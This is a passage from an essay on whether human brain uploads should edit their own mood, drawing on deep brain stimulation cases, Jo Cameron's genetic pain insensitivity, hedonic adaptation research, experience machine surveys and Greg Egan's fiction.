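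The effect of stimulation depends on where the current goes as well as how strong it is. One of 20 Parkinson's patients treated with brain stimulation at one hospital, a 65-year-old woman, became acutely depressed when doctors stimulated a point two millimetres below the one that relieved her symptoms. The depression was reversible. An engineer working on an upload could aim more precisely, but only if she knew which cells to stimulate.

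Doctors have also tried to treat depression by stimulating the medial forebrain bundle, a set of fibres that runs through many of the places where rats most eagerly stimulate themselves. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (2022) explains the reasoning by contrasting rats, which will run uphill and jump hurdles for this stimulation, with depressed people, who often cannot rouse themselves to pursue things they normally care about. The paper also repeats an unpublished story about macaques that would not let go of the control after a session, until a mechanic at the air-force base where they lived pulled it away with a motor built to retract an aeroplane's landing gear.

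Wanting things more could help someone with depression, because it might get her out of bed and back to her friends, whose company she would then enjoy. It would do her no good if the stimulation increased only her desire for more stimulation. An upload with low energy could face a similar choice between an edit that made ordinary life more attractive and one that made only the edit itself attractive.

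### Restoring Monday's Ines

Suppose Ines, the uploaded translator, gives herself a pleasure button on Monday and by Friday does nothing but press it. Her friends could remove the craving by reloading the state she saved on Monday morning, whereas Portenoy's patient could not return to the brain she had before her operation. This is a big advantage because the restored Ines would have none of the lasting brain changes that addiction can cause. Robinson and Berridge explain that repeated use of addictive drugs can make a vulnerable person's dopamine system more reactive to reminders of the drug. The change can last for months or years after she stops, which helps explain why people relapse long after withdrawal ends.

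But she would still be the person who was about to install the button, and if nobody told her what had happened, she would probably install it again. A letter from Friday's Ines might not help, since she could write that the week had been the best of her life. A log of how she had spent her time would be more useful, because it would show that she had stopped answering messages from people she loved.

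Restoring her also erases everything since the save. Losing a week might be tolerable, but some harms develop slowly. By the time her friends noticed the compulsion, removing it this way might also mean losing two years of work and friendships. Friday's Ines might also object to being replaced.

A restored version would not remember the button, so nobody could ask her whether it had felt good. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On wireheading* worried that stimulation might give patients a fierce desire to press the button without making them happy, and that when asked about it afterwards they might say whatever seemed likely to get the button back. He proposed guaranteeing that no answer would ever restore it, which he admitted might amount to torture. An experimenter could make the same promise to a copy of Ines, but the copy might not believe it. In principle, the experimenter could instead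 return the copy's dopamine system to its Monday state and leave her memories of the week alone. That copy could describe the experience without craving it, but the experimenter would need to know which parts of the simulated brain held the memories and which the craving.

### Locks and a second Ines

Portenoy's patient asked her family to keep the stimulator from her in order to limit her own later choices, which philosophers and economists call precommitment. This failed because her family could give the device back, and she knew how to persuade them. After considering cases like hers, the blogger behind Jahsonic writes that he used to believe in complete sovereignty over one's own body, but no longer opposes protecting people from overuse.

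Software could enforce limits more reliably than a tired relative. Before trying the button, Ines could set a maximum strength and a daily limit, and delay any increase until 30 days after she asks for it. She should always be able to turn the stimulation down or off at once, in case it becomes unbearable. Somebody else would also have to hold the password, because Portenoy's patient tampered with her device without any engineering training, and an upload who could edit her own code would find tampering easier.

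A waiting period works best against cravings that pass. If the craving lasts for months, Ines may ask every day and get her increase on the thirtieth day. So she could give the decision to a copy of herself, made on Monday, who has never used the button. The copy would know better than any doctor what Ines cared about, and would not have the craving.

The guardian could also keep up with Ines. If she runs 100 times faster than a human brain, a doctor who checks on her once a day leaves her alone for 100 days of her own time between visits. A copy on equally fast hardware could check on her once a week in her time. If each check took an hour, running the guardian would add only about 0.6% to the cost of running Ines, because a week has 168 hours.

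After ten years of Ines's life, the guardian would have lived through 522 hours, or about three weeks, so she would still want almost exactly what Ines wanted on the Monday they separated. That makes the guardian hard to corrupt. But Ines may have changed for good reasons that have nothing to do with the button, and she would be living under the authority of a much younger self. The guardian could spend more time with Ines and learn to understand her new life, but the guardian would then become easier to persuade and might begin to want a button of her own.

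She would also have to decide what to do with a request like the 33-year-old patient's. A guardian who refused every increase would protect Ines from what happened to Portenoy's patient, but would also refuse a modest and perhaps reasonable wish to be happier. The strength of the wish would not help her tell a reasonable wish from a compulsion, since a person can want something intensely and enjoy it little. She would learn more from how Ines spends a day when the setting is higher, and from whether Ines can turn it down for a week without begging to have it raised again.

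## People born with little pain or anxiety

Before approving a modest, permanent rise in Ines's mood, her guardian would want to know whether anyone with a similarly high mood has lived well for years. The patients with electrodes offer little evidence, because they were ill beforehand and most of them had a button or dial to fixate on. People whose genes have kept their pain or anxiety low since birth are a better comparison.

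### Jo Cameron

Jo Cameron, a retired teacher in the Scottish Highlands, has lived for more than 70 years with very little pain and, by her own account, no worry. Her doctors noticed when she was 66, after surgeons removed a small bone from the base of her thumb. The operation usually hurts badly afterwards, but she took nothing stronger than paracetamol. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes the geneticists' findings without naming her.

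The human body makes anandamide, a substance that acts on the same receptors as cannabis, and an enzyme called FAAH breaks it down. Cameron has two genetic variants that reduce FAAH. One is a common variant found in about a quarter of all copies of the FAAH gene. The other is a deletion of about 8,000 letters of DNA in a neighbouring gene, which the team named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained 70% more anandamide than that of four comparison subjects, and about three times as much of two related substances. Her son has the deletion but not the common variant, and he is partly insensitive to pain. Her mother and daughter don't have the deletion and seem to feel pain normally.

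She rated her pain after the thumb operation at 0 out of 10. After a hip replacement the year before, all her ratings were 0 except for a single 1. At 70 she scored 0 out of 21 on a standard anxiety questionnaire and 0 out of 27 on a depression questionnaire (the paper gives the maximum as 29). Both questionnaires count symptoms, so her scores show that she reported none, but not how far above neutral her mood is. Habib and colleagues call her happy and optimistic, based on an impression rather than a measurement.

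She told The New York Times that she had felt sad when people close to her died (*How Pain Tolerance and Anxiety Seem to Be Connected*, 2019). According to Ariel Levy's profile in The New Yorker, partly reposted by patience_limited in *A world without pain*, she has never felt extreme grief, rage or dread, and has never had a fight with her husband of 25 years. Another passage from the profile, included in NextDraft's *Pain and Buffering*, says that when something bad happens, she immediately looks for a way to improve things and doesn't dwell on it.

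The harms are mostly physical. Smithsonian Magazine reports that she broke her arm at eight and told nobody for days. She has often burned herself and noticed only when she smelled her flesh, and she has scars on her arms and hands. By the time doctors diagnosed the arthritis in her hip, the joint was badly worn. She also forgets words in mid-sentence and misplaces her keys. The variants may be responsible, since mice without working FAAH have short-term memory problems, but many people in their sixties with ordinary genes would report the same lapses.

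So at least one person has combined very low anxiety with a career, two children and a long marriage. A single case can't show how often people with so little anxiety do this well. *The Woman without Pain* (2020) notes that the scientists studying her wonder how much of her character comes from the mutations. She also came to their attention because she lived long enough to need a thumb operation. Someone with the same mutations who had died at 20 in an avoidable accident would probably never have reached a geneticist.

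### Copying her chemistry

Research since 2019 has made it look less simple for an engineer to give Ines a temperament like Cameron's by slowing the breakdown of anandamide in her simulated brain. *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues, 2023) reports that cutting the same stretch of DNA out of human kidney cells in a dish reduced the cells' output of FAAH instructions by about half. Boosting FAAH-OUT instead raised that output by about 60%. FAAH-OUT therefore seems to control FAAH, which would explain how a gap outside the FAAH gene can weaken it.

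The researchers also grew skin cells from Cameron and four other women. In Cameron's cells, 797 genes were more than twice as active as in the other women's, and 348 were less than half as active. Some of these differences probably have nothing to do with FAAH, since any two people's cells differ. BDNF, a gene that affects mood, was about ten times as active as normal. Nobody has tested whether it is also more active in her brain.

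Drug companies have been trying to block FAAH for more than 20 years, but none of their drugs had come into medical use by 2023. One caused a fatal brain reaction in a trial by acting on other targets. Another, PF-04457845, blocks FAAH almost completely and seems safe, but it did not relieve the pain of arthritic knees. It also has no obvious psychoactive effect, according to *Circuit‐Selective FAAH Inhibition Suppresses Experimental Absence Seizures*. Adults who took it evidently did not come to feel as little pain and anxiety as Jo Cameron.

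Timing may be part of the reason, because Cameron's brain developed with extra anandamide from the start. *Congenital Pain-Insensitivity Syndromes in Perioperative Anesthesia and Analgesic Target Identification* (Mckenzie, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from another gene, PRDM12. Mice that lost it as embryos grew up with impaired pain sensing, whereas mice that lost it as adults kept most of their responses to pain. An upload of an adult would already have an adult's wiring. To give her a temperament like Cameron's, an engineer might have to create the connections that a lifetime of extra anandamide would have produced, and nobody knows which those are.

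### Pain without its warning

People with congenital insensitivity to pain are much worse off than Cameron. In most of them, the nerve cells that detect damage never developed or cannot send signals. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl who at six months bit her fingers while teething and showed no distress. At four she broke a bone in her foot, and because it didn't seem to hurt, doctors mistook the redness for an infection and did not X-ray the foot for weeks.

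*Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* (Zhang, Sharif and colleagues, 2016) describes five adults who had all lost the ends of fingers or toes after small injuries became infected. Three had bitten off the tips of their tongues as children, two had no useful sight in one eye, and one had lost a leg below the knee. In a form of the condition that also prevents sweating, 35 patients at one centre needed 358 procedures under anaesthetic between 1990 and 2013, about ten each.

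Most of the burns, bites and neglected fractures happened because nothing hurt, but painlessness doesn't explain every problem. Zhang and colleagues' patients also make too few tears to protect their eyes, and nobody knows why they catch so many infections.

These patients are not unusually happy, so their cases don't show that happiness is dangerous. The five adults feel the normal range of emotions, including painful ones. A 37-year-old woman in *Case Report* had never felt physical pain until she gave birth, after which she developed lasting nerve pain. Her brain had always been capable of pain, but the usual signals had never reached it. Cutting off an upload's pain signals would therefore remove a warning of injury but might leave grief, loneliness and even some kinds of pain unchanged.

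Because an upload has no flesh, the dangers it faces would be more like an unpaid hardware bill or a client who cheats, and worry is the feeling that warns of those. If Ines deleted her capacity to worry, she might be as exposed as the girl who bit her fingers. The girl's parents and doctors found a partial substitute for pain in teaching and reasoning, and by the age of five she had learned to stop biting. Ines could similarly put the bill in her calendar, but that only works for dangers she can foresee.

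### Why good news wears off

Cameron's cheerfulness seems to depend little on what happens to her. Other people are more affected by events, but often for a shorter time than they expect. *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman, made this idea famous. On a scale from 0 to 5, 22 lottery winners rated their present happiness at 4.0 on average, and 22 people who lived near them rated theirs at 3.8, a gap too small to mean much in groups of this size. The average for 29 people with paralysis after an accident was about 3.0. The accident victims were clearly less happy than the others, so the study doesn't prove that people get used to anything, as popular accounts often claim. It also didn't measure anyone's happiness before the win or accident.

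*Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness* (2003), by Richard Lucas and colleagues, used a German survey that had followed the same people for 15 years. On average, people became slightly more satisfied with life around the time of their wedding and then returned to their earlier level. In further work on the same survey, people who had lost a job did not fully regain their earlier satisfaction even after they found another. Lucas found in 2007 that the onset of a long-term disability lowered satisfaction by between 0.4 and 1.3 standard deviations, depending on the group, and that people adapted little afterwards. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini reported in 2020 that large prizes in Swedish lotteries raised life satisfaction for more than a decade, though they had less effect on happiness.

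Twins provide evidence that people differ in the level they return to. For *Happiness Is a Stochastic Phenomenon* (1996), David Lykken and Auke Tellegen gave twins a wellbeing questionnaire and later repeated it with some of them. An identical twin's earlier score predicted a person's later score about four-fifths as well as the person's own earlier score did. They concluded that genes account for about 80% of the differences in the stable part of wellbeing, and for around half of the differences on any one day. A later meta-analysis by Meike Bartels put the second figure at 36%. Lykken and Tellegen also suggested that trying to be happier might be as futile as trying to be taller, but Lykken later took this back. High heritability doesn't make change futile, since height is highly heritable and whole populations have still grown taller on better food.

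A small calculation shows why an edit to the baseline might outlast a pay rise. Suppose Ines's baseline is 6 out of 10 and that each week her mood closes a tenth of the distance back to it. A pay rise lifts her to 8. After n weeks her mood is

6 + 2 × 0.9ⁿ

so after 20 weeks it is about 6.2. If an engineer raises the baseline to 8 instead, her mood after n weeks is 8 − 2 × 0.9ⁿ, which after 20 weeks is about 7.8. The process that wears away the pay rise now carries her up to the new level and holds her there.

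The tenth is invented, and the studies of unemployment and disability show that circumstances can sometimes have lasting effects. Some laboratory evidence supports the distinction, though. Robb Rutledge and colleagues (2014) had volunteers gamble for small sums and repeatedly rate their happiness. The ratings depended heavily on whether recent results had beaten expectations, and moved around a constant that differed from person to person. If a programmer added a pound to every prize, the gamblers would soon expect it, but nothing in the study's equation for happiness would gradually cancel a rise in the constant.

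But the constant in an equation doesn't identify what to edit in the brain. If Ines's simulated brain adapted to extra serotonin, the edit would have lifted her mood only temporarily, as a pay rise does. To make the change last, the engineer would have to alter whatever sets the level her mood returns to.

### Moving the whole scale

The British philosopher David Pearce has argued since *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) that we should use biotechnology to abolish suffering. He proposes to replace pain with "gradients" of wellbeing, so that people would still feel better or worse as things went well or badly, but even their worst moments would be pleasant. He would keep these differences in feeling because he thinks they guide us.

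Suppose hedonic tone runs from −5 to +5, with zero as neutral. If we add 6 to everything, it runs from +1 to +11, and the gap between any two experiences stays the same. The table compares this edit with removing everything below zero and with shrinking bad feelings to a fifth of their size.

| Experience | Now | Add 6 | Remove everything below zero | Shrink bad feelings to a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
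| Burning a hand | −5 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| A dull contract | −1 | +5 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Dinner with friends | +3 | +9 | +3 | +3 |

If Ines removed everything below zero, a burn would feel no worse than a dull contract, and she would feel no more reason to avoid one than the other. Congenital insensitivity removes physical pain in the same way. Cameron's emotions look more like the last column, since she can be sad but not desperate. None of these people has had the whole scale moved up with every difference intact, so their cases don't directly test Pearce's proposal.

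In many decisions he is clearly right about differences. If Ines prefers dinner at +3 to a contract at −1, she will also prefer dinner at +9 to the contract at +5. The same holds under uncertainty, because adding 6 to every possible outcome raises every option's average by 6 and leaves their order unchanged.

The edit can change how someone ranks their options when one of them is to feel nothing, because that stays at zero. Suppose Ines averages +1 a day and someone offers her an upgrade that would raise this to +2 but has a 20% chance of deleting her for good. If she cares only about her average hedonic tone, she should accept, since 0.8 × 2 is 1.6. After an edit that adds 6 to everything she feels, she should refuse, since she would be giving up a certain +7 for 0.8 × 8, which is 6.4. The edit has made her more careful with her life, which answers one common worry, that contented people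 would not bother to protect themselves.

How long each option lasts can also change which one ranks higher. Suppose Ines's computer pauses her whenever she finishes a job, and she can either work briskly for two hours at +1 an hour or dawdle for five hours at 0. Before the edit, brisk work has the higher total hedonic tone, 2 to 0. After the edit adds 6 to every hour, dawdling wins by 30 to 14 because it gives her three more pleasant hours. Real people don't choose by adding up hedonic tone, so these totals don't predict what she would do. But they show that an edit can preserve every difference between feelings and still change what it makes sense to do.

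### Would +1 be enough of an alarm?

Pain interrupts what a person is doing. A burn that feels like −5 makes her drop the pan mid-sentence, before she has compared it with how she felt a moment earlier. She might not drop the pan if the burn felt like +1, even if she had been at +7 just before.

The surgeon Paul Brand treated people with leprosy, which can destroy the nerves that carry pain, and his patients kept injuring their numb hands and feet. As he and Philip Yancey recount in *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993), his team built gloves and socks with pressure sensors that gave a warning sound or light, but patients often ignored the warnings. The team then tried an electric shock to a part of the body that could still feel, and some patients switched the device off when they wanted to do something that would set it off. Brand gave up the project, convinced that a warning had to hurt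 and had to be out of the patient's control.

Pearce has also suggested replacing pain with mere information from artificial sensors that feel nothing. Brand's experience counts against this proposal, but less against gradients. A beep didn't make Brand's patients feel any worse, whereas a fall from +7 to +1 would take away most of Ines's enjoyment, and she might hurry to get it back. An engineer could also make a burn seize her attention without hurting. In people, hurting and seizing attention nearly always come together, so there is little evidence about whether one would work without the other.

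A harder case for Pearce is an event that Ines can do nothing about. Suppose her closest friend is deleted and she drops from +7 to +2. This is still bad for her in one ordinary sense, because she would have felt better if it had not happened, but she would mourn in a state more pleasant than most of her days before the edit. Someone who thinks of pleasure as a feel or tone can accept this as a more pleasant form of sadness. Someone who follows Brentano will ask what she is pleased about. Nothing has gone wrong if she is enjoying the evening light and is sorry about her friend, but if the edit works by making the death itself seem agreeable, it has changed what her friend meant to her.

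+1 might also stop feeling pleasant. If well-being depends partly on comparison with what one is used to, an upload who had lived for years between +1 and +11 might come to experience +1 as agony. Cameron's case is mild evidence against this, because a lifetime without despair hasn't made small disappointments unbearable to her.

### Mania and contentment

Mania, which can follow a small change in a patient's stimulator setting, is the most alarming evidence against raising mood. But mania also increases energy, wanting and confidence, and it distorts the differences in feeling that Pearce wants to keep. The prospect of a ruinous purchase, which would normally feel like −3, feels like +5. If every feeling rose by the same amount, the purchase would still look worse than keeping the money. However, engineers would have to work on the same brain systems that go wrong in mania, so an edit meant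 to raise only mood might raise confidence too. They could test for this in a trial by asking edited copies to estimate their chances in bets whose odds the experimenter knows, and it would be reassuring if the copies' mood rose but their overconfidence didn't.

Excessive contentment would be harder to spot because it causes no crisis. *The Optimum Level of Well-Being* (Shigehiro Oishi, Ed Diener and Richard Lucas, 2007) compared people who rated their happiness or life satisfaction as high as possible with people who rated theirs slightly lower. The most satisfied tended to have somewhat lower incomes and less education than those one or two steps down, perhaps because they saw less reason to change anything, but they did best in close relationships and voluntary work. These are correlations, and good relationships may well cause high ratings rather than result from them. Still, they suggest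 that people at the top of the present scale can function well, with different strengths from the people just below.

The most satisfied people in these surveys still had bad days and could still feel pain. They are a reasonable guide to what might happen if Ines moved up by a point or two. But nobody has lived as she would after a rise of six points, when her worst day would be pleasant and her best would be better than anything a human has felt.

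## Experiments on the happiness pill and the experience machine

Researchers have asked students, online volunteers, philosophers and large samples of the public whether they would want to be happier than they are. The question varies, but researchers usually offer people a machine or a pill. The machine comes from a thought experiment by the American philosopher Robert Nozick.

### Nozick's tank

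Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asked readers to imagine a tank in which neuropsychologists could give them any experience they liked. A person in the tank would think and feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend, while electrodes supplied the experience. She would choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and once inside she would not know she was in a tank. Nobody outside would need her, since everyone else could plug in too.

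Nozick thought we would refuse the experience machine for three reasons. We want to do things, not merely experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who floats in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind nor anything else. We also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can build. In a 1989 version, he made the choice last for life and added that we want our emotions to fit the facts. He described someone who is happy only because critics, spouse and children all hide their contempt, and said few of us would call that a wonderful life.

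If hedonism is right and only feelings make a life go well, the tank offers about the best life anyone could have. So if most of us would refuse it, we seem to care about something besides feelings. This doesn't prove hedonism false, because people can be wrong about what is good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, which is that so many people care about reality because it is in fact good for them. Other plausible explanations would weaken this inference, and people might refuse the tank out of fear, habit or a sense of duty.

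Nozick also imagined a transformation machine, which would turn you into any sort of person you wanted to be, as long as you remained yourself. This is much closer to a mood edit than the experience machine is. He said that nobody would use it to become an ideal person and then plug into the experience machine, but he didn't argue that people would refuse the transformation itself. He objected that all such machines live our lives for us, which seems to describe the experience machine better than it describes a higher baseline mood.

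### Asking people who are already inside

In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, De Brigard (2010) suspected that people refuse the machine because they are attached to the life they have, whether or not it is real. This would be an example of status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. To test for it, De Brigard asked undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all their lives because of a mistake, and to say whether they wanted to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% of those told nothing about their real life chose to leave. When the real life was in a maximum security prison, 13% did, and when it was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% did.

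If students had cared about reality above all, far more of them should have left for Monaco. But each group had only 24 students, so the 54% is compatible with a true figure from about a third to three quarters. Leaving the machine also meant losing everyone they had ever known, and preferring one's friends to strangers isn't a bias. The philosopher Basil Smith raised this objection in 2011, and his surveys suggested that this loss explained part of the result.

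Dan Weijers looked for a version in which neither option was the status quo. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013), he gave seven different scenarios to first-year marketing and philosophy students. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 66 preferred reality. Another group read about a stranger called Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and that nearly all his best experiences came from the machine. Boris must now choose one permanently, and he will not remember choosing. About 55% of 77 students said the machine would be best for him, which is hard to distinguish from an even split in a group that size.

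Acceptance rose from 16% to 55%. In his 2018 slides, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers attributes about 16 percentage points of the increase to rewriting the story to remove distractions, 12 to letting people choose for a stranger instead of themselves, and 12 to splitting the stranger's past evenly between the machine and reality.

The slides also report two new online surveys of American adults. Of 140 people, 42% said they should accept a permanent place in a machine. Weijers told another 101 that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would never be in contact again. Acceptance rose to 68% and refusals fell from 58% to 32%, so nearly half of the reluctance in the first survey seems to have come from not wanting to lose particular people.

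People still seem to value contact with reality. Rowland (2017) changed Boris's story in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* so that he would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people told him to choose reality. Rowland suggests that many people care about both pleasure and reality, and will give up reality if the gain in pleasure is large enough. That would also explain why De Brigard's students were so much keener to avoid prison than Monaco. Lorenzo Buscicchi, a philosopher who defends hedonism, objects to comparisons like Rowland's because choosing reality in them doesn't mean giving up any pleasure. Someone who cared about reality only slightly, or merely suspected that it might matter, would have no reason not to choose it.

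Professional philosophers refuse the experience machine more often than most other groups. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about 77% said they would not enter the machine and 13% said they would. Carrier, a historian who blogs about philosophy, thinks the result is largely useless because nobody can tell how the philosophers understood the question. For *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Guido Löhr gave philosophers several versions of the choice and found them only slightly more consistent than other people. De Brigard still holds his earlier view, and in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) he adds risk aversion to the reasons people might refuse.

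### A pill in place of the tank

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared the experience machine with less drastic offers, including a pill that improves how well a person functions and an "experience pill". Taking the experience pill every day for life would make a person's experiences almost entirely pleasurable without harming their long-term health. Only 29% of people accepted the machine, but 53% accepted the experience pill.

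Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, argues that this result provides little evidence on Nozick's question. Pills are more familiar than tanks, and a person who takes this one still sees the world as it is, so she has to choose between pleasure and feelings that suit the situation. That makes the result less useful for testing hedonism but more useful for predicting what uploads would do, because a mood edit offers much the same choice.

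An essay on the blog Hands and Cities points out that a person in a machine can have more or less contact with reality, depending on whether other conscious people share her world, how wrong she is about that world, how wrong she is about the world outside, and whether she knows she is in a machine. Someone in Nozick's tank does badly on all four counts. Suppose instead that Ines raises her baseline from six to seven. She may live in a virtual flat, but she knows it is virtual, her friends are real people, and her clients read her translations. The edit changes none of this, and she can keep working towards the same goals.

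The machine surveys don show how many people would object to the edit itself. The edit changes a person's temperament and leaves her surroundings alone, whereas the machine can do the reverse. Someone might enter the machine precisely because she wants to stay as she is and have better things happen to her. So although 42% of people would give up reality and their friends to be happier, it doesn't follow that at least 42% would accept the same happiness from an edit that let them keep both. The jump from 29% to 53% seems to support that minimum, but the same objection applies to it.

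Nozick's remark about fitting emotions also applies to edits. He wanted "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to", and an upload who feels cheerful whatever happens doesn't have that. The experience pill comes close to this because it would make almost everything pleasurable, which may be why 47% refused it. But if Ines has good friends and work she values, yet usually feels flat, her present mood doesn't fit her life, and raising her baseline by one point would make it fit better.

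### Traits that feel like oneself

In the four studies in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to improve various abilities and traits. People were much more reluctant to change traits they considered fundamental to who they were. They were more willing to take a pill to concentrate better than one to feel more at ease in company.

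Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) reports how people ranked 19 traits from most to least fundamental to identity. Kindness came first, then empathy, self-confidence and mood. Reflexes came last, just below rote memory. When people explained their reluctance to modify themselves with drugs, they most often mentioned authenticity.

The ability to recover emotionally ranked eighth and mood ranked fourth, so Ines might be less uneasy about an edit that helped her get over bad news in three weeks instead of ten than about one that made her more cheerful all the time. Both could improve her average mood, but the quicker recovery wouldn't change her ordinary days.

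Hanson reported the study on his blog Overcoming Bias and concluded that few people want to improve their empathy, self-confidence or self-control. Philosophy, Etc. (2009), another blog, replied that the study doesn't support this, because Riis and his colleagues asked about taking drugs. Someone might be glad to become kinder but not want to take a pill to do it. The objection matters less for uploads, since a mood edit is at least as artificial as a drug. But it means that an upload who refuses an edit may still want its effects and look for them in a new job or a new friend.

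Hanson's readers suggested other explanations. One was that asking for more of a socially prized trait sounds like admitting a lack of it. Another reader had imagined becoming kinder to everyone, and found the idea much more attractive once he pictured being kind only where kindness was called for. People probably react similarly when they imagine being happier. They will refuse the change if they picture someone grinning through a funeral, although even Jo Cameron was sad when people close to her died.

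A change of wording removed most of the reluctance. When an advertising line presented the same drug as enabling a person's fundamental self instead of enhancing it, people became more interested and no longer preferred to improve the less fundamental traits. Depressed patients sometimes say that treatment has made them feel like themselves again, so the description can be accurate. But a company selling mood edits would use it either way, and an employer could use it to get workers to accept an edit that mainly benefited the employer.

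Riis and his colleagues also found that people's moral judgments of an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves. Uploads might therefore vote to permit edits that most of them would never use.

A more recent survey suggests that the purpose of a change matters as much as its danger. *Human Enhancement Technologies* asked 5,614 American adults about genetic changes and implants, varying what each one was for and how bad its side effects were. Calling a technology an enhancement instead of a repair put people off about as much as severe side effects did. A sizable minority would not adopt any of them, even for a large benefit. None of the technologies was for improving mood, but the 33-year-old patient who asked his doctors for a happier setting was also asking for an enhancement instead of a repair.

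### Happiness against health, purpose and family

People may be reacting to how strange the machines and pills are, but economists have also asked about more familiar choices. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and a colleague described pairs of options and asked people which they would choose and which would make them happier. In one pair, the first job paid $80,000 a year and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while the second paid $140,000 and left time for six.

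The two answers matched about 83% of the time, though much less often for some choices than for others. People who chose the option they expected to make them less happy often did so because they expected it to give them more purpose, control over their lives or social status, or to make their families happier.

For *Would You Choose to Be Happy?* (2017), Matthew Adler, Paul Dolan and Georgios Kavetsos asked nearly 13,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between a happier life and one with more of something else, such as income, health, education or career success. People mostly chose the happier life. The main exception was health, which many people chose over happiness.

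These surveys don't imply that 17% of uploads would refuse a mood edit. In the jobs example, a person can't have the extra sleep without losing $60,000. An edit that raised only Ines's mood wouldn't lower her salary or harm her health, so most of the reasons people gave for choosing less happiness would not apply, except for purpose and control. The upload who deleted her boredom lost interest in her history of her home town, and Portenoy's patient lost control of her days. People who turn down happiness for purpose would have good reason to turn down edits like those, and the surveys suggest that many would.

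### Would real uploads answer the same way?

Smith also objected that someone filling in a questionnaire about the machine can't put herself in the position of a person who really has to choose. Buscicchi replies that this is an advantage, because philosophers want a calm judgement about what is valuable, and someone standing beside a real machine might be too frightened to give one. He accepts that the survey answers don't show what people would do if the machine existed. But we want to know what uploads would do, so Smith's objection is serious here.

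About a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's survey gave reasons that ignored the terms of the story, for example that the machine might break down. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts these answers as failures of imagination, since the story says that the machine works. A real upload would have no such guarantee, so she would be right to worry about a botched edit or about who had written it. Some uploads would refuse for that reason alone, and others would agree to the edit after a trial on copies had gone well.

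Status quo bias would at first make uploads reluctant to edit themselves. *The Reversal Test* (2006), by Bostrom and Toby Ord, proposes a way to check for this bias. A person who doesn't want to raise some trait should ask whether she would like to lower it. If she wants neither, she must think its present level is about the best possible, and she should be able to say why. Ines would presumably not want her baseline lowered from six to five. If she also refuses to raise it to seven, she must think genes and upbringing happened to leave her at exactly the right level, which would be a remarkable coincidence. She can reply that she knows how to live at six and that any change carries some risk. Those are good reasons to go slowly and keep a saved copy, but they don't justify refusing ever to try.

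Once an upload has tried being happier, status quo bias would favor keeping the change. The machine and the pill were both offers for life, but an upload could agree to spend a month at seven and then return to six automatically. By the end of that month, seven would feel normal to her, and going back would be the change. Half of De Brigard's students, asked to imagine that they already lived in an experience machine, wanted to stay even if they would be rich outside it. If uploads are like them, many who would never have bought a permanent edit might keep one after a free month, and that choice alone would not show that they were better off. Whoever chose the default setting would have a lot of influence over how most uploads felt.

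A new upload may not have a status quo to preserve. If a scan of the brain's wiring misses mood, as Mandelbaum argues, engineers would have to set the starting levels of serotonin and dopamine, perhaps by aiming for an ordinary day in the person's life. If her last ten years had been miserable, they would have to choose between an ordinary day from those years and one from before. She could tell them in advance which she preferred, but they would be setting her mood either way.

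Early uploads would also not be a random sample of the people surveyed. In the first of his 2018 surveys, Weijers found that people were more willing to enter the machine if they were interested in virtual reality or had recently felt depressed. Each extra point of interest in virtual reality, on a seven-point scale, cut the odds of staying out by about 37%. If a person of average interest has a 58% chance of staying out, an otherwise similar person with interest three points higher has about a 26% chance. Weijers warns that some of these links may be due to chance, because he tested many possible predictors without correcting for how many he tested. Neither interest in virtual reality nor depression made a clear difference in his other survey.

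Still, people who volunteer to be uploaded are probably less wary of technology than the average student, and so more likely to try an edit. But someone who uploaded because she was dying and wanted to go on being the same person might guard her temperament more closely than the people Riis and his colleagues questioned.

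## Self-editing characters in Greg Egan's fiction and the reasons to refuse

The people in those surveys did not have to live with their answers, but two of the novelist Greg Egan's characters do, one in *Permutation City* (Egan, 1994) and the other in *Reasons To Be Cheerful* (Egan, 1997). Egan worked out in unusual detail what each character can change, so the stories are useful for testing reasons to accept or refuse a mood edit. They are not evidence about how real uploads would fare, because Egan chose the outcomes.

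### Peer and his exoself

Peer is an upload living in 2050. He has an exoself, a program without consciousness that can adjust any part of his simulated brain and body. Before he climbs down the glass wall of an infinitely tall skyscraper, he removes his need for food, drink, sleep, sex, company and even a change of scenery, and sets the exoself to keep these needs away. He also gives himself false memories of having always been on the wall. The descent is then "the purest joy he could imagine". When he likes how he feels, he saves a snapshot of it to bring back later.

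His lover, Kate, plans to hide a copy of herself in a private city for very rich uploads, and asks him to send a copy too. The idea frightens him, because however much he has changed, there has only ever been one of him. He can't concentrate, so he opens a menu of saved and invented states of mind and picks "clarity". In that state he decides his fear is a leftover human delusion, and he agrees to go.

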